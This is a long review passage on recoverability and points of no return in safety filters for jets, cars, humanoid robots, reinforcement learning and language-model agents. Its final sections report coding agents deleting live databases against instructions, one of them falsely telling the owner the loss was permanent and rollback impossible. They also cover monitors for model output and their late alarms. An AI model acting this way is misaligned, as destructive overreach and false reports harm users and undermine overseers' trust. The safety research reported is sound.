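The jet can come closer to a boundary in the air before turning if it banks more steeply. At 200 m/s, a level turn has a radius of about 2.4 km at a bank of 60 degrees and 1.1 km at 75 degrees. The steeper turn takes 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit the researchers set for the flights.

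In one test, the jet had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and it did so even when the pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor. In another, the pilot flew towards a virtual fence, and the filter turned the jet parallel to it. The pilot tried to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but the filter almost cancelled the commands. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in some of them. The filter limited only the commanded g-force, and the real aircraft overshot the command in a way the simplified model did not predict.

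Mixing the commands means intervening earlier than Auto-GCAS aims to. Guardrails became active relatively far above the floor, which Singletary and colleagues list as a limitation. When the pilot kept pushing down, the jet bobbed gently as control shifted back and forth. A steeper change in λ would reduce both problems but leave the pilot less control near the limit. The flights show that the method works on a real jet with a real pilot, but every boundary was imaginary and the floor was flat, so they didn't test how it would perform over mountains.

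### Time to manoeuvre and time to react

Two measures show how close a car is to an inevitable collision state, the robotics term for a doomed state. The *time to manoeuvre* is how long the driver can wait before starting a particular manoeuvre and still prevent the crash. The *time to react* is the longest time to manoeuvre over all available manoeuvres, so it is the same as the lead time before the boundary.

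For the earlier car, 60 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, the time to manoeuvre for braking is the 1.75 s already calculated. If moving 2 m sideways is enough to miss the obstacle, a swerve at 8 m/s² takes 0.7 s and 14 m, so the driver can wait 2.3 s before steering. The time to react is therefore 2.3 s, but it drops to 1.75 s if a lorry in the next lane blocks the swerve. Below about 11 m/s (41 km/h), stopping takes less distance than this swerve, so the driver can wait longer to brake than to steer.

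The more familiar *time to collision*, the lead time before failure if nothing changes, is 3 s here. Emergency braking systems can use it when one car follows another. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, warn that it works poorly at junctions. Its common form treats each car as a point moving at constant velocity. Two points on crossing paths rarely reach the crossing at exactly the same moment, so the calculation usually predicts no collision.

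### Finding the last moment in recorded trips

Testing warning metrics requires knowing when each crash became unavoidable. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, work this out after the trip, using the recorded paths of the other vehicles. For each time step, an optimisation program searches for any sequence of braking, accelerating and steering that the tyres could deliver and that would have kept the car from hitting them. If no such sequence exists, the collision is unavoidable from that step on.

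The answer depends on two simplifications. Yan and colleagues assume that the other drivers would have acted the same way whatever the car did, which is reasonable only over a short time. The basic version of the program also doesn't require the car to stay on the road, so it can count a swerve into a ditch as an escape and place the boundary too late.

They used the method to compare three metrics on 5,050 simulated motorway trips, 50 of which ended in a crash. The metrics are based on different assumptions about what the vehicles will do next.

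| Metric | Other vehicles | Own car | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | keep their speed and heading | keeps its speed and heading | misses a car cutting in from another lane |
| PEGASUS Criticality Metric | keep their speed and heading | takes evasive action | misses an aggressive cut-in |
| MPrISM | one of them does its worst | responds as well as it can | raises an alarm at harmless lane changes |

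In one recorded crash, another car cut in sharply. The PEGASUS metric predicted that this car would keep its heading and leave room to escape, so it gave no alarm even when the collision was already unavoidable. MPrISM gave an alarm at that moment. During a harmless overtake, however, MPrISM assumed that the car alongside would steer into the overtaking car and predicted a collision within 0.6 s. Part of that error arose because MPrISM treats each car as a circle, and the circles overlapped when the cars themselves would not have touched.

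MPrISM detected the largest share of the dangerous moments, but a larger share of the PEGASUS metric's alarms than of MPrISM's were correct. When Yan and colleagues required the alarm to come 0.5 or 1 s before the boundary, all three metrics generally detected fewer dangerous moments. Yan and colleagues suggest using MPrISM in a system that guards an automated car and the PEGASUS metric to judge a car's driving in road tests.

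The study counts every alarm in a trip without a crash as false, even if the car came within a moment of an unavoidable collision. The trips contain about one crash per 40 km, far more than real traffic does. On real roads, a much larger share of the alarms would be false because there are many more safe moments for each dangerous one.

### What the other drivers might do

The ground doesn't move, so a jet's point of no return depends on the jet and the map, but a car's also depends on what other people do. Suppose two cars travel one behind the other at 20 m/s, and the second driver takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the first car keeps its speed, any gap is enough. If it also brakes at 8 m/s², the second needs a gap of 10 m. If it hits a lorry and stops dead, the second needs 35 m. With a gap of 20 m, the second car is safe in the first two cases but outside the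 safe set in the third.

As with robots in crowds, planning for the worst case can rule out ordinary behaviour. A filter that allowed for an oncoming car swerving across the line at the last moment would never let the car pass oncoming traffic. One compromise is to assume that other drivers follow certain rules. Yan and colleagues mention Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which calculates safe distances from such assumptions, taking traffic rules, visibility and responsibility into account. These distances protect the car only from drivers who behave as assumed.

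Knowing what the others did also changes the meaning of "unavoidable". In the cut-in crash, the collision was unavoidable for the car that Yan and colleagues examined, given where the other car went. If the other driver had steered back, there might have been no crash, so the same state could be unrecoverable in one recording and recoverable in another. A monitor on the road has no record of what other drivers will do next, so it can't match the boundary found afterwards, however well it models its own car.

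### When the tyres lose their grip

On a slippery road, a car can steer clear of an obstacle and then spin. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, a method from June 2026, therefore counts loss of stability as a failure alongside collision. It calculates one number from the distance between the car and the obstacle, treating both as rectangles, and another from the car's sideways slip and rate of turn. Both are negative when the car is safe. After scaling them to similar sizes, it combines them:

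h = (1/κ) ln(e^(κ h_collision) + e^(κ h_stability))

This is a smooth approximation to the larger of the two numbers. It exceeds the larger number by at most ln 2/κ, so any error it introduces is on the cautious side.

The method uses the negative of the combined number as the margin function and learns a worst-case safety value from recordings of real cars driven at their limits. In a second stage, it trains the driving policy with this value as a safety cost. A multiplier weighs the cost against the reward, and training adjusts the multiplier to keep the cost within its limit.

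In simulation and with a real car on slippery surfaces, the policy reached its goal more often than the comparison methods, steered more smoothly and kept a larger safety margin. Unlike with Auto-GCAS, no separate system takes over at the last moment, because the policy itself has learned to keep away from the boundary. As with Wang and Zhang's method, the boundary depends on which manoeuvres the recordings contain.

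### Driving models that barely brake

An automated car may need far more notice of a hazard than the physical minimum a perfect driver would need. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six driving models built on large networks trained on images and text or on video. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, where the vehicle would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 s later. They then compared each model's four-second plan for the edited scene with its plan for the original.

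Theodoridis and colleagues found that, with half a second of notice, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22 percent of the samples from one dataset and 28 percent from the other. Half a second before hitting a stationary object, a car travelling at v m/s is 0.5v metres away and needs v²/16 metres to stop, so it can stop in time only below 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. With one second of notice, the limit doubles to 58 km/h. The vehicles were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h, which is why the study found no samples in which braking would have been too late at the longer notice times. The check doesn't include steering, but in half a second a swerve at 8 m/s² moves a car only 1 m sideways.

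The models usually failed even when there was plenty of time. In the best result, with a standing pedestrian 2 s ahead, 62 percent of the plans were unsafe. The researchers also tested three models on unedited images of a stationary vehicle, changing only the speed reported to the model. With 1.5 s of notice, braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough, but at most 1 percent of the plans were safe. Excluding unavoidable collisions changed the models' improvement scores by at most 0.2 percentage points, so such collisions explain almost none of the failures.

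Two of the six models generate written reasoning before a plan. For most inserted pedestrians, the reasoning included the need to slow down or stop, but the plans braked too little. More trial-and-error training would not easily have fixed this in ReCogDrive, another of the six. Theodoridis and colleagues sampled 32 plans for each of 300 dangerous scenes, and only 1.3 percent of these groups of 32 would have reinforced a safe plan, because the model rarely generated one.

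They instead gave ReCogDrive examples of correct braking, mixed with ordinary driving and scenes in which the object stood safely to one side. After this short training, the share of safe plans for the real stationary vehicles rose from 7 to 54 percent, and the model's score for ordinary driving barely changed. The test covers only a single plan, so it doesn't show whether a model that keeps replanning would brake harder as the car got closer.

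### Editing a policy only where it can recover

Retraining a whole driving policy can spoil what it already does well. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, November 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a second network that corrects it only in selected states. Guan and Li first estimate the original policy's *feasible set*, the states from which it stays safe by itself. They let the policy drive in simulation and label every state in a safe run 1. If a run ends in a collision or off the road, they label all its states up to the failure 0. They then train a network F to predict these labels.

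The next step is to find states outside the feasible set from which a different sequence of actions leads back into it without a failure. The value G of a state follows the β^k rule of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*: it shrinks with the number of steps k in the quickest safe return and is zero if there is none. The second network learns corrections that make the return as quick as possible. As it improves, more states turn out to be recoverable, so the method updates G and the corrections in turn. The edited policy is

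edited action = original action + g × correction

where the gate g is either 0 or 1. It opens when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 keeps the gate from flickering.

In one scenario, a car is slowing for a red light while another waits at the side to pull out. Under the original policy, the first car keeps slowing, the other moves off, and they collide after 14.1 s. With editing, the gate first opens at 9.0 s and the first car speeds up. Two more short corrections follow, and it passes the other car with 0.53 m to spare. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections and kept the timing of the others, the cars collided.

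They tested the method on 1,708 simulated city scenarios and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which retrained the whole policy on the same dangerous scenarios. The last row follows from the other two.

| | Original policy | Retrained policy | Edited policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, of 244 | – | 111 | 117 |
| Safe scenarios made unsafe, of 1,464 | – | 593 | 13 |
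| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 726 | 140 |

The two methods repaired about the same number of scenarios, but retraining caused many more new failures than it removed. Guan and Li report a 48 percent reduction in safety incidents, which counts only the repairs. The 13 new failures lower the reduction to 43 percent.

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof requires exact values of F and G and a predictable world. In the red-light scenario, the other car followed its recorded path whatever the edited policy did. A real driver might have braked on seeing the car speed up, or might have pulled out sooner, and half a metre leaves little margin for that.

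"Recoverable" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because the car must be able to get back to where the original policy can drive safely. In a simple test with a motorway and a slip road, Guan and Li found states on the slip road from which some policy could keep the car safe forever, but none could return it to the original policy's feasible set. G is zero in those states, as in doomed ones. If the car enters such a state with the gate closed, the gate stays closed and the original policy carries on towards the crash. The original policy also remains in control in a doomed state, even if harder braking would soften the impact.

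## What a humanoid robot does once it is bound to fall

A humanoid robot that can no longer stay upright can still influence how it lands. There is no time to call a person, but instead of trying to balance until it hits the ground, the robot can use the last fraction of a second to turn its head and hands away from the impact. However, protective movements such as folding the legs also bring the robot down, so a robot that makes them while it could still recover causes its own fall.

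### When a fall is certain

Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 0.7 m above the ground and a push sets it moving forwards at v m/s. In a simple model that keeps the centre of mass at this height, the robot can stop only by pressing on the ground at least v × √(0.7/9.81), or 0.27v metres, ahead of the point directly below its centre of mass. At 0.4 m/s this distance is 11 cm, so if the robot's toes reach 15 cm ahead of that point, it can stop by pressing down on them. At 0.8 m/s the distance is 21 cm, which is beyond its toes, so the robot is bound to fall unless it steps forward quickly enough.

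Switching off a humanoid robot doesn't make it safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that an ordinary industrial machine is safe once it has stopped, and stays safe without power. A humanoid can fall if it stops too abruptly, and it still needs a working controller to stay upright after stopping. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a given emergency-stop controller can still bring the robot safely to rest. The monitor can then trigger the stop while it can still work. Control also helps once the robot is falling. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a robot whose motors produced no torque during the fall underwent higher accelerations and joint forces than robots that controlled their fall.

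### A second's notice on the Digit robot

In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) measured how early a neural network can predict that Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 m tall and weighing 48 kg, will fall. They pushed the robot while it stood still, either suddenly or with gradually increasing force. Forty times a second, the network predicts whether the robot will fall from the last ten sets of readings, which cover a quarter of a second. Two other networks estimate how much time is left before the fall. The researchers wanted at least 0.2 s of warning.

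In 200 simulated tests with pushes to the middle of the back, the network raised no false alarms. It predicted falls 0.42 s after the push on average, and 1.17 s before the fall.

The 1.17 s is lead time before failure, but the study also gives evidence about the point of no return. At each alarm, the researchers switched from the standing controller to the manufacturer's controller, which has built-in fall prevention. It kept the robot upright in 97 percent of the runs that would otherwise have ended in a fall, so nearly all the alarms came while the robot could still recover. The network predicts that the standing controller will fail, which is useful for switching to a better one. If the same alarm had triggered a protective fall, almost all those falls would have been unnecessary.

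The network had learned only from pushes to the back. When Prabhakaran and colleagues pushed the simulated robot at 16 points on its front, back and sides, the false positive rate rose to 13 percent for pushes from the side. Extra training on side pushes cut the overall false positive rate to 0.3 percent or less, but the average lead time fell from about 1.4 to 1.2 s.

They then pushed a real Digit with a pole. The network predicted a fall after four of eight sudden pushes and three of six gradual ones, with an average of 1.04 s to spare. Each prediction took only 6 ms. Because the recovery controller took over at every alarm, nobody knows which pushes would have toppled the robot. The hardware runs therefore confirm that the network is fast enough but give little evidence about its accuracy. Accuracy can drop sharply on a real robot, as it did for the monitor of Chen and colleagues.

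### Learning to fall

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system that hands control of a walking robot to a protective policy only when it predicts an unavoidable fall. They used the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. To collect falls, they simulated 81,920 runs with problems such as shoves, slips, obstacles, noisy sensors and delayed commands.

The researchers labelled the states by time alone. In a run that ended in a fall, they counted every state in the first two thirds as safe and every state in the last 0.1 s before the robot hit the ground as falling, and they left the states in between out of training. A 3 s run has 2 s labelled safe, 0.9 s unlabelled and 0.1 s labelled falling. By the last 0.1 s, recovery is almost certainly impossible, but the point of no return probably lies earlier, in the unlabelled stretch. The researchers didn't test whether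 another controller could have saved the robot there.

Labelling a longer stretch as falling makes the network warn earlier and raise more false alarms.

| States labelled as falling | False alarms, share of stable states | Lead time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Last third of the run, no unlabelled states | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

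The paper's main figures are in the second row, although its text attributes them to the 0.1 s window. They are percentages of individual states, and the network checks 50 states a second. A single false alarm is enough to put the robot on the ground, and at a rate of 0.06 percent, the network would wrongly flag nearly two states a minute if the robot always walked in conditions as rough as those in the tests. Ordinary walking should cause fewer false alarms, and there were none when the researchers gently pushed the real robot.

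The protective policy learns from simulated falls that last 0.8 s each. Its reward subtracts penalties for overloaded joints and motors, and for contact forces:

contact penalty = average of wF over the parts in contact + 0.3 × the largest wF

F is the force on a body part beyond that part's own weight, and w is the part's sensitivity, set to 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for the shoulders and shanks, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. One newton on a hand therefore counts as much as 2,000 on the torso. The trained robot usually pulls in its legs so that its lower body lands first. It also braces itself with its elbows while flipping its hands upwards, and sometimes turns its waist through 180 degrees, which no person could do.

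Meng and colleagues compared the policy with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls.

| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force | Average peak joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Let the motors only slow the joints | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
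| Protective policy | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

The paper reports that, in simulation, its policy reduces contact force by 68 percent and torque by 78 percent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with the easy alternative of using the motors only as brakes, the reductions are 59 and 57 percent. On the real robot, the researchers measured only the largest impulse (force multiplied by time) over 0.1 s, which was 22 percent lower than with braking motors. This is close to the 18 percent reduction in simulation, but it doesn't test the much larger reductions in force and torque. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

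### Giving up too early or too late

SafeFall offers only two options, carrying on or falling. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third for robots that perform flips. If a flip goes wrong, an *abort policy* can abandon it and try to land the robot on its feet. A protective fall is the last resort.

One network estimates the probability that the flip policy will get the robot through the next second without anything but its feet touching the ground. Another makes the same estimate for the abort policy. The robot continues the flip while the first estimate is above 0.2. Below that, it aborts if the second estimate is above 0.87 and otherwise goes into a protective fall. During a flip, it can switch from aborting to a protective fall, but it can't go back to aborting after that, and it can't resume the flip after either. The training labels come from simulations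 that run each policy from states in which it would be in control, so they show whether that policy can keep the rest of the robot off the ground, which SafeFall's time-based labels do not.

The table gives results for front flips by a simulated G1 under strong disturbances. All three backup arrangements use the same alarm to stop the flip.

| Policies available | Flips completed | Falls | Head touches the ground | Average peak head force in a fall |
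|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 955 N |
| Flip and protective fall | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 22 N |
| Flip and abort | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 1,076 N |
| All three | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 29 N |

When a protective fall was the robot's only fallback, it ended up on the ground in 40.4 percent of runs. With the abort policy instead, it stayed on its feet in an additional 33 percent of runs, so about four in five protective falls were avoidable. The alarm also interrupted some flips that would have succeeded, which lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, or 4 percent of successful flips, even though Ju and colleagues had chosen a threshold that allowed at most 1 percent false alarms on separate test runs.

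Switching too late causes damage when the abort policy fails. A robot that cannot switch to a protective fall keeps trying to land on its feet until it crashes, and the force on its head then averages more than 1,000 N. The full system avoids this by giving up on the landing sooner. Per 100 flips, it has about 19 more falls than the system with only the abort policy, but 3.4 fewer falls in which the head touches the ground. It therefore falls five or six more times for each head impact it prevents, which is worthwhile only if a protected fall does less than about a fifth of the damage of a head impact.

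The robot doesn't have to commit to one backup at the first alarm. When Ju and colleagues let it switch from a failing abort to a protective fall, the average head force in a fall was less than half what it was when the robot kept to its first choice.

They also trained predictors on the same flips with labels like SafeFall's. With at most 1 percent false alarms per run, these predictors detected 79 to 86 percent of falls, on average 0.2 to 0.3 s ahead. The new predictor detected 92 percent, 0.42 s ahead. Labelling a longer stretch as falling helped the SafeFall-style predictors only up to 0.5 s.

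On a real LimX Oli, another humanoid, the researchers triggered the backup policies by hand during side flips. The abort policy landed the robot on its feet in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall kept its head and hands safe in 12 of 16. In trials of the full system, the policy that ended up in control succeeded at its task in 15 of 18. The researchers had raised the alarm threshold for these trials so that the backups would take over more often.

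*Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the switch by training a single policy to steady the robot, soften its falls and get it up again. The policy uses a depth camera and can handle stairs. In simulation, the robot was standing again within 7.5 s after 91 percent of falls, compared with 81 percent for a version without the camera. In the hardware tests of falling, however, the researchers kept the policy off until the robot had tilted by 20 degrees, so those tests don't show how well it prevents a fall from the start.

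Ju and colleagues tried to merge their separate policies into one network. The merged network that protected the head best still let it touch the ground in 10 percent of runs, compared with 1.6 percent for the separate policies. The researchers conclude that the merged networks learned how to fall but not when to give up the flip.

### What to minimise when every option fails

A general learning agent also needs an objective for states in which every action ends in failure. Several recent methods of safe reinforcement learning use two objectives, as the method of Yang and colleagues does. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, measure violation with a function h(s), which is positive when state s violates the constraint. (Positive values mark danger here, the reverse of the earlier sections.) Their agent's aims are:

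in recoverable states: maximise reward while keeping h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step

in doomed states: minimise the largest future value of h(s_t)

A learned safety value determines which aim applies, so nobody has to choose how to weigh safety against reward. The second aim favours actions that should make the worst violation smaller, but Li and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee recovery. Errors in the learned value can leave the agent pursuing reward in a doomed state close to the boundary.

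The second aim depends on how one measures a violation. Suppose one option causes a violation of severity 5 for 1 second, and another causes one of severity 2 for 10 seconds. Minimising the peak severity selects the second option, but minimising the total over time selects the first, because its total is 5 (5 × 1) and the second's is 20 (2 × 10).

The right measure of an impact depends on how it causes damage. A 35 kg robot that lands at 3 m/s has to lose 105 N·s of momentum however it falls. Stopping in 20 milliseconds takes an average force of 5,250 N, while stopping in 100 milliseconds takes 1,050 N. To protect its camera, the robot should therefore reduce the peak force. For a motor, duration matters too. With SafeFall, the robot's joints reach 2.5 times their rated torque on impact, which Meng and colleagues consider acceptable because such motors can usually withstand three to five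 times their rated torque briefly. A smaller overload could still burn out a motor if it lasted long enough.

The choice of body part can also reverse a ranking. Averaged over all the flips in the previous table, counting those without a fall as zero, the peak force on the head is about 8 N with all three policies and 80 N with only flip and abort. The peak force on any part except the feet is about 530 N with all three policies and 160 N with only flip and abort.

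A peak carries little information if the designer records only whether a violation occurs. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, present FOCAL, a method that learns from fixed records. It sets h to −1 in safe states and 25 in all others, so the peak is 25 for a light touch and for a wreck. Training uses the discounted safety equation. If a violation is certain to come in k steps, the exact solution of that equation is

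26γ^k − 1

which falls as k grows, so the agent gains by postponing the violation. Once the violation has begun, the value is 25 whatever happens next. The exact value therefore gives the agent no reason to end the violation quickly.

A large penalty can make up for much of the delay that discounting causes in an alarm. With γ = 0.99 and h = 25 in unsafe states, the value is positive as early as 324 steps before the violation. If h were 1 in those states, the value would be positive only within the last 68 steps.

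Both methods are designed to minimise the peak, but the benchmarks measure accumulated cost. A method passes one of FOCAL's 26 tasks if its average cost per run stays within a limit. Only FOCAL and FISOR passed every task, and FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on average in two of the three task groups. On two tasks with a speed limit, Li and colleagues' agent exceeded the limit for an average of at most 0.5 steps per run, when 25 were allowed. Agents score well on these benchmarks mostly by never becoming doomed. A run without a violation has a peak and total of zero, so it can't show which measure works better past the boundary.

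### Spending the last resources on a diagnosis

A robot that waits for clearer signs of a fall uses up the time it needs to protect itself. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) studies this conflict for any resource that an agent can't replace. In its example, a rescue robot is 200 m underground with 14 percent of its battery left. Its sensor readings could mean a methane leak or smoke from a fire. It can use 6 percent of its battery to test the gas, or the same amount to open ventilation doors, which would make the main shaft a safe way out in either case. It can't do both and still reach the surface.

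Guo and Wang call the first choice *distinguishing* and the second *homogenizing*, which means changing the situation until one plan works for every remaining explanation. Suppose ventilating uses 6 percent of the battery and the way out then uses 7, for a total of 13. Testing also uses 6 percent, but the way out then uses 5 if the gas is methane and 9 if it is smoke, for a total of up to 15. With 14 percent left, only ventilating is certain to work.

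The smallest starting budget with which some strategy can guarantee success, at a chosen level of confidence, is the *last identifiable margin*. In this example it is 13 percent. When chance plays no part, one can calculate it by working backwards:

B(C, s) = min{ cost of the cheapest plan that works for all causes in C, min over actions of the worst case of [cost of the action + B afterwards] }

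where C is the set of causes that are still possible and s is the current state. With a smaller budget the robot may still get out by luck, but no strategy can promise it.

Real tests are noisy, so the robot needs enough evidence to tell two causes apart. Guo and Wang prove that, with an allowed failure probability of δ, the evidence has to reach at least

kl(1 − δ − g, δ)

where g is the probability that the robot ends in a state where one plan suits both causes. The function kl measures how different two probabilities are. For δ = 0.1, the requirement is 1.76 if the robot never reaches such a state, 0.51 if it does so 40 percent of the time, and zero from 80 percent upwards.

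The planner, Risk-Budgeted Compatibility Planning, looks a few steps ahead and considers only plans with an estimated failure probability of at most 10 percent under every plausible cause. From these it picks the plan with the best worst-case chance of success. If no plan qualifies, it uses a fallback already checked for all the causes. If it has no such fallback, it takes the plan with the lowest worst-case failure probability. This is another case of changing the objective when the preferred one can't be met.

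Guo and Wang tested the planner in two simulations, one of a computer network with a hidden fault and one of a damaged robot crossing a grid. Each simulation also had a version with sudden losses of resources. The planner stayed within the 10 percent limit in all four settings. Its worst-case success score was 0.007 to 0.35 higher than that of the best competing method that also met the limit.

When resources could suddenly drop, two rival methods that focused on diagnosis failed in 25 to 40 percent of cases under the worst fault, because they had used up the resources they needed for recovery. Another rival method, which combined success and failure into one score, had the highest success score on the grid with sudden losses, 0.91, but failed in 32 percent of cases under the worst fault.

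To find the source of the planner's advantage, Guo and Wang replaced the homogenizing actions with dummy actions that carried the same penalty but after which different causes still needed different plans. The score fell by 0.12 to 0.34, exactly as much as when they removed the homogenizing actions. Ju and colleagues' abort policy has a similar advantage, because the robot can try to land on its feet without knowing whether a push or a faulty motor spoiled the flip.

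The planner needs a list of possible causes and good estimates of how each plan would turn out under each cause. If the true cause is missing from the list, a plan that passes every check can still fail.

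## Irreversible actions by language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model reads a written description of its situation and chooses actions, such as editing a file, paying a bill or deleting a database. A single command can take it from an ordinary state to an unrecoverable one, whereas a humanoid robot usually tilts before it falls, and a monitor can measure the tilt. Whether a mistake is permanent depends on backups, access rights and cancellation terms, which the description often leaves out.

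### A false report of permanent loss

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent made by the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. The agent also told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved version, would not work, but the rollback worked.

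Besides deleting the data, the agent wrongly judged the loss to be permanent, which is a false alarm in recoverability estimation. Most false alarms cause an unnecessary stop, but this one could have led to the data being lost for good, because an owner who believes that a loss is permanent has no reason to try a rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's answer. Most of the details come from his posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Masad also announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

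People can also misjudge whether an action is reversible. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a business that stored its data with the cloud provider Railway. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, a single command erased both the data and the backups on the same storage volume, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway at first seemed unable to recover either, but later restored the data, apparently in full. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Railway said it also keeps disaster backups. The data was recoverable throughout, but only by people with access that neither the agent nor the customer had.

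When a customer deletes a project on Railway's website, the company waits 48 hours before erasing the data, as Abdelwahab explains on its blog. The command that the agent used had no such delay until Railway added one after the incident. The delay moves the point of no return to two days after the command, but the owner still has to notice the deletion within that time.

### A safety value learned from text

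*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a safety filter for language-model agents. Like the filters for robot arms, it learns a safety value and a recovery policy together, but its input is text. In the main test, a model steers a simulated car past two round obstacles to the end of a track. Every half second, the model receives a written description of the car's position, heading and the distances around it. It answers A, B or C to steer right, go straight or steer left. The car moves at a constant 10 m/s and can't brake.

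ReGuard is itself a small language model, with about a billion parameters. A language model normally scores every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the score determines how likely the model is to choose that token. Pandya and colleagues retrained the model so that the score of each answer became the safety value of the action it stands for. The recovery policy chooses the answer with the highest score. They trained ReGuard with a discounted safety Bellman equation, using the car's actual distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. ReGuard therefore learned from what happened to the car, whereas many filters for language models learn from judgements of whether a text looks dangerous.

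The table shows how often the car reached the goal when each policy steered all the way.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the policy that was given the exact state. The two general models were not trained for this task and are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would drive.

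ReGuard predicted whether a safe action existed much better than it predicted its own failures. On the first task, Pandya and colleagues found that its predictions almost always matched those of the monitor with the exact state, with an F1 score of 0.99. To test the second, they let the car take a proposed action and then handed control to ReGuard's recovery policy. ReGuard had rejected only 56 percent of the actions after which that policy failed. It had learned fairly well when the best possible policy could still recover, but it overestimated its own ability to do so, which means it can intervene too late.

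The discount is unlikely to be the cause, because it makes estimates more cautious when the task includes reaching a goal.

### Alarms that come too late

Most filters for language models classify proposed outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues trained such a filter for the driving task, modelled on LlamaGuard. Their filter predicted whether the next action would cause a failure, but not whether that action would make a later failure unavoidable.

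The car moves 5 m per step and its tightest turn has a radius of 12 m. Each obstacle has a radius of 10 m, so a car heading straight for the centre of one can turn away only if it is at least 8.4 m from the edge. Suppose the car is 12 m from the edge and the agent proposes to go straight. The step would leave the car 7 m away, where a collision is unavoidable, but a monitor that checks only the next action allows it because the step itself doesn't cause a collision. The monitor also allows the second step, which ends 2 m from the edge, and blocks only the third, which would hit the obstacle.

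In the tests, this monitor did not raise the share of runs that reached the goal. It had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action. A real car would have kept moving towards the obstacle. Pandya and colleagues then gave the monitor a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9 percent of runs when it drove the whole way. This hardly helped, because the policy usually took over too late to recover. ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with each of the three driving models it guarded, although the researchers trained it only once.

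In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. With advice at dangerous moments, the driver's success rate rose from 45 to 64 percent. When the driver was set to do the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent, the rate rose from 26 to 42 percent. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action in this test, so the remaining failures don't measure how well it can find that action. They do show that a state can be recoverable if the driver takes the advised action but not if the driver ignores it.

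*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability analysis while a model is still writing. The state is the model's internal activity, each new token is a step, and the failure set contains harmful text. A learned safety value can flag a text before the harmful words appear, and small changes to the internal state can steer the model away from them. Because a program can stop the text after any token, no unfinished text makes harmful output unavoidable. The warning is therefore a prediction of what the model will write if nobody intervenes. Pandya and colleagues point out that methods of this kind evaluate the text but not what happens when somebody acts on it.

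### Sorting actions by whether an agent can undo them

ReGuard needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. Nobody has one for all the databases, mailboxes and payment systems that an agent might use. Several researchers therefore classify the actions instead of simulating their consequences.

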